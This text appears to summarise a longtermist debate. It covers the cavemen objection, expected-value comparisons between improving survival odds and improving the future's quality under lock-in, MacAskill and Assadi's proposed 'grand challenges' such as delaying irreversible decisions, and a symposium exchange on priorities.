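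Bentham's Bulldog considers the objection that we may be like cavemen, who could have done nothing useful for the distant future. He replies that we will probably soon have AI powerful enough to start transforming space, and that a decision to start may be irreversible. If he is right, our position is very different from the cavemen's. But a later generation may still make that decision, or our efforts now may have no predictable influence on it.

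In the earlier case, with an 80 per cent chance of survival and a future worth 10 per cent of its potential, raising survival by one percentage point adds 0.1 points of expected value. Raising the value of the future by one point adds 0.8 if the improvement lasts. If the improvement disappears unless lock-in happens soon, it adds more than the survival gain only if the chance of lock-in soon is above one in eight. MacAskill's claim that lock-in is more likely than extinction isn't enough to show that the chance is that high, because he puts the chance of total extinction at only 1 to 5 per cent. The required chance is also higher than one in eight because a project has to survive whatever happens before lock-in.

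MacAskill and Assadi propose that people who care about the long term should work on "grand challenges", events in which our decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. These include existential risks, but also the rights of digital minds and the division of space. They suggest delaying irreversible decisions where possible, for example by giving major treaties an expiry date or temporarily banning claims to territory beyond the Earth. Delay could help even someone who doesn't know which values are best, as long as it doesn't leave the world in greater danger.

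During the symposium, one user asked what people would do differently if they changed their minds about survival and flourishing. Another participant found it surprisingly hard to think of examples, because a slower and more careful transition to advanced AI would probably help with both. He suggested that someone focused on extinction should give more attention to asteroids, supervolcanoes and keeping AI under control, and someone focused on the quality of the future should give more to the rights and welfare of digital minds. He was unsure about pandemics, because one that nearly destroyed civilisation might end liberal democracy or might frighten the survivors into cooperating.
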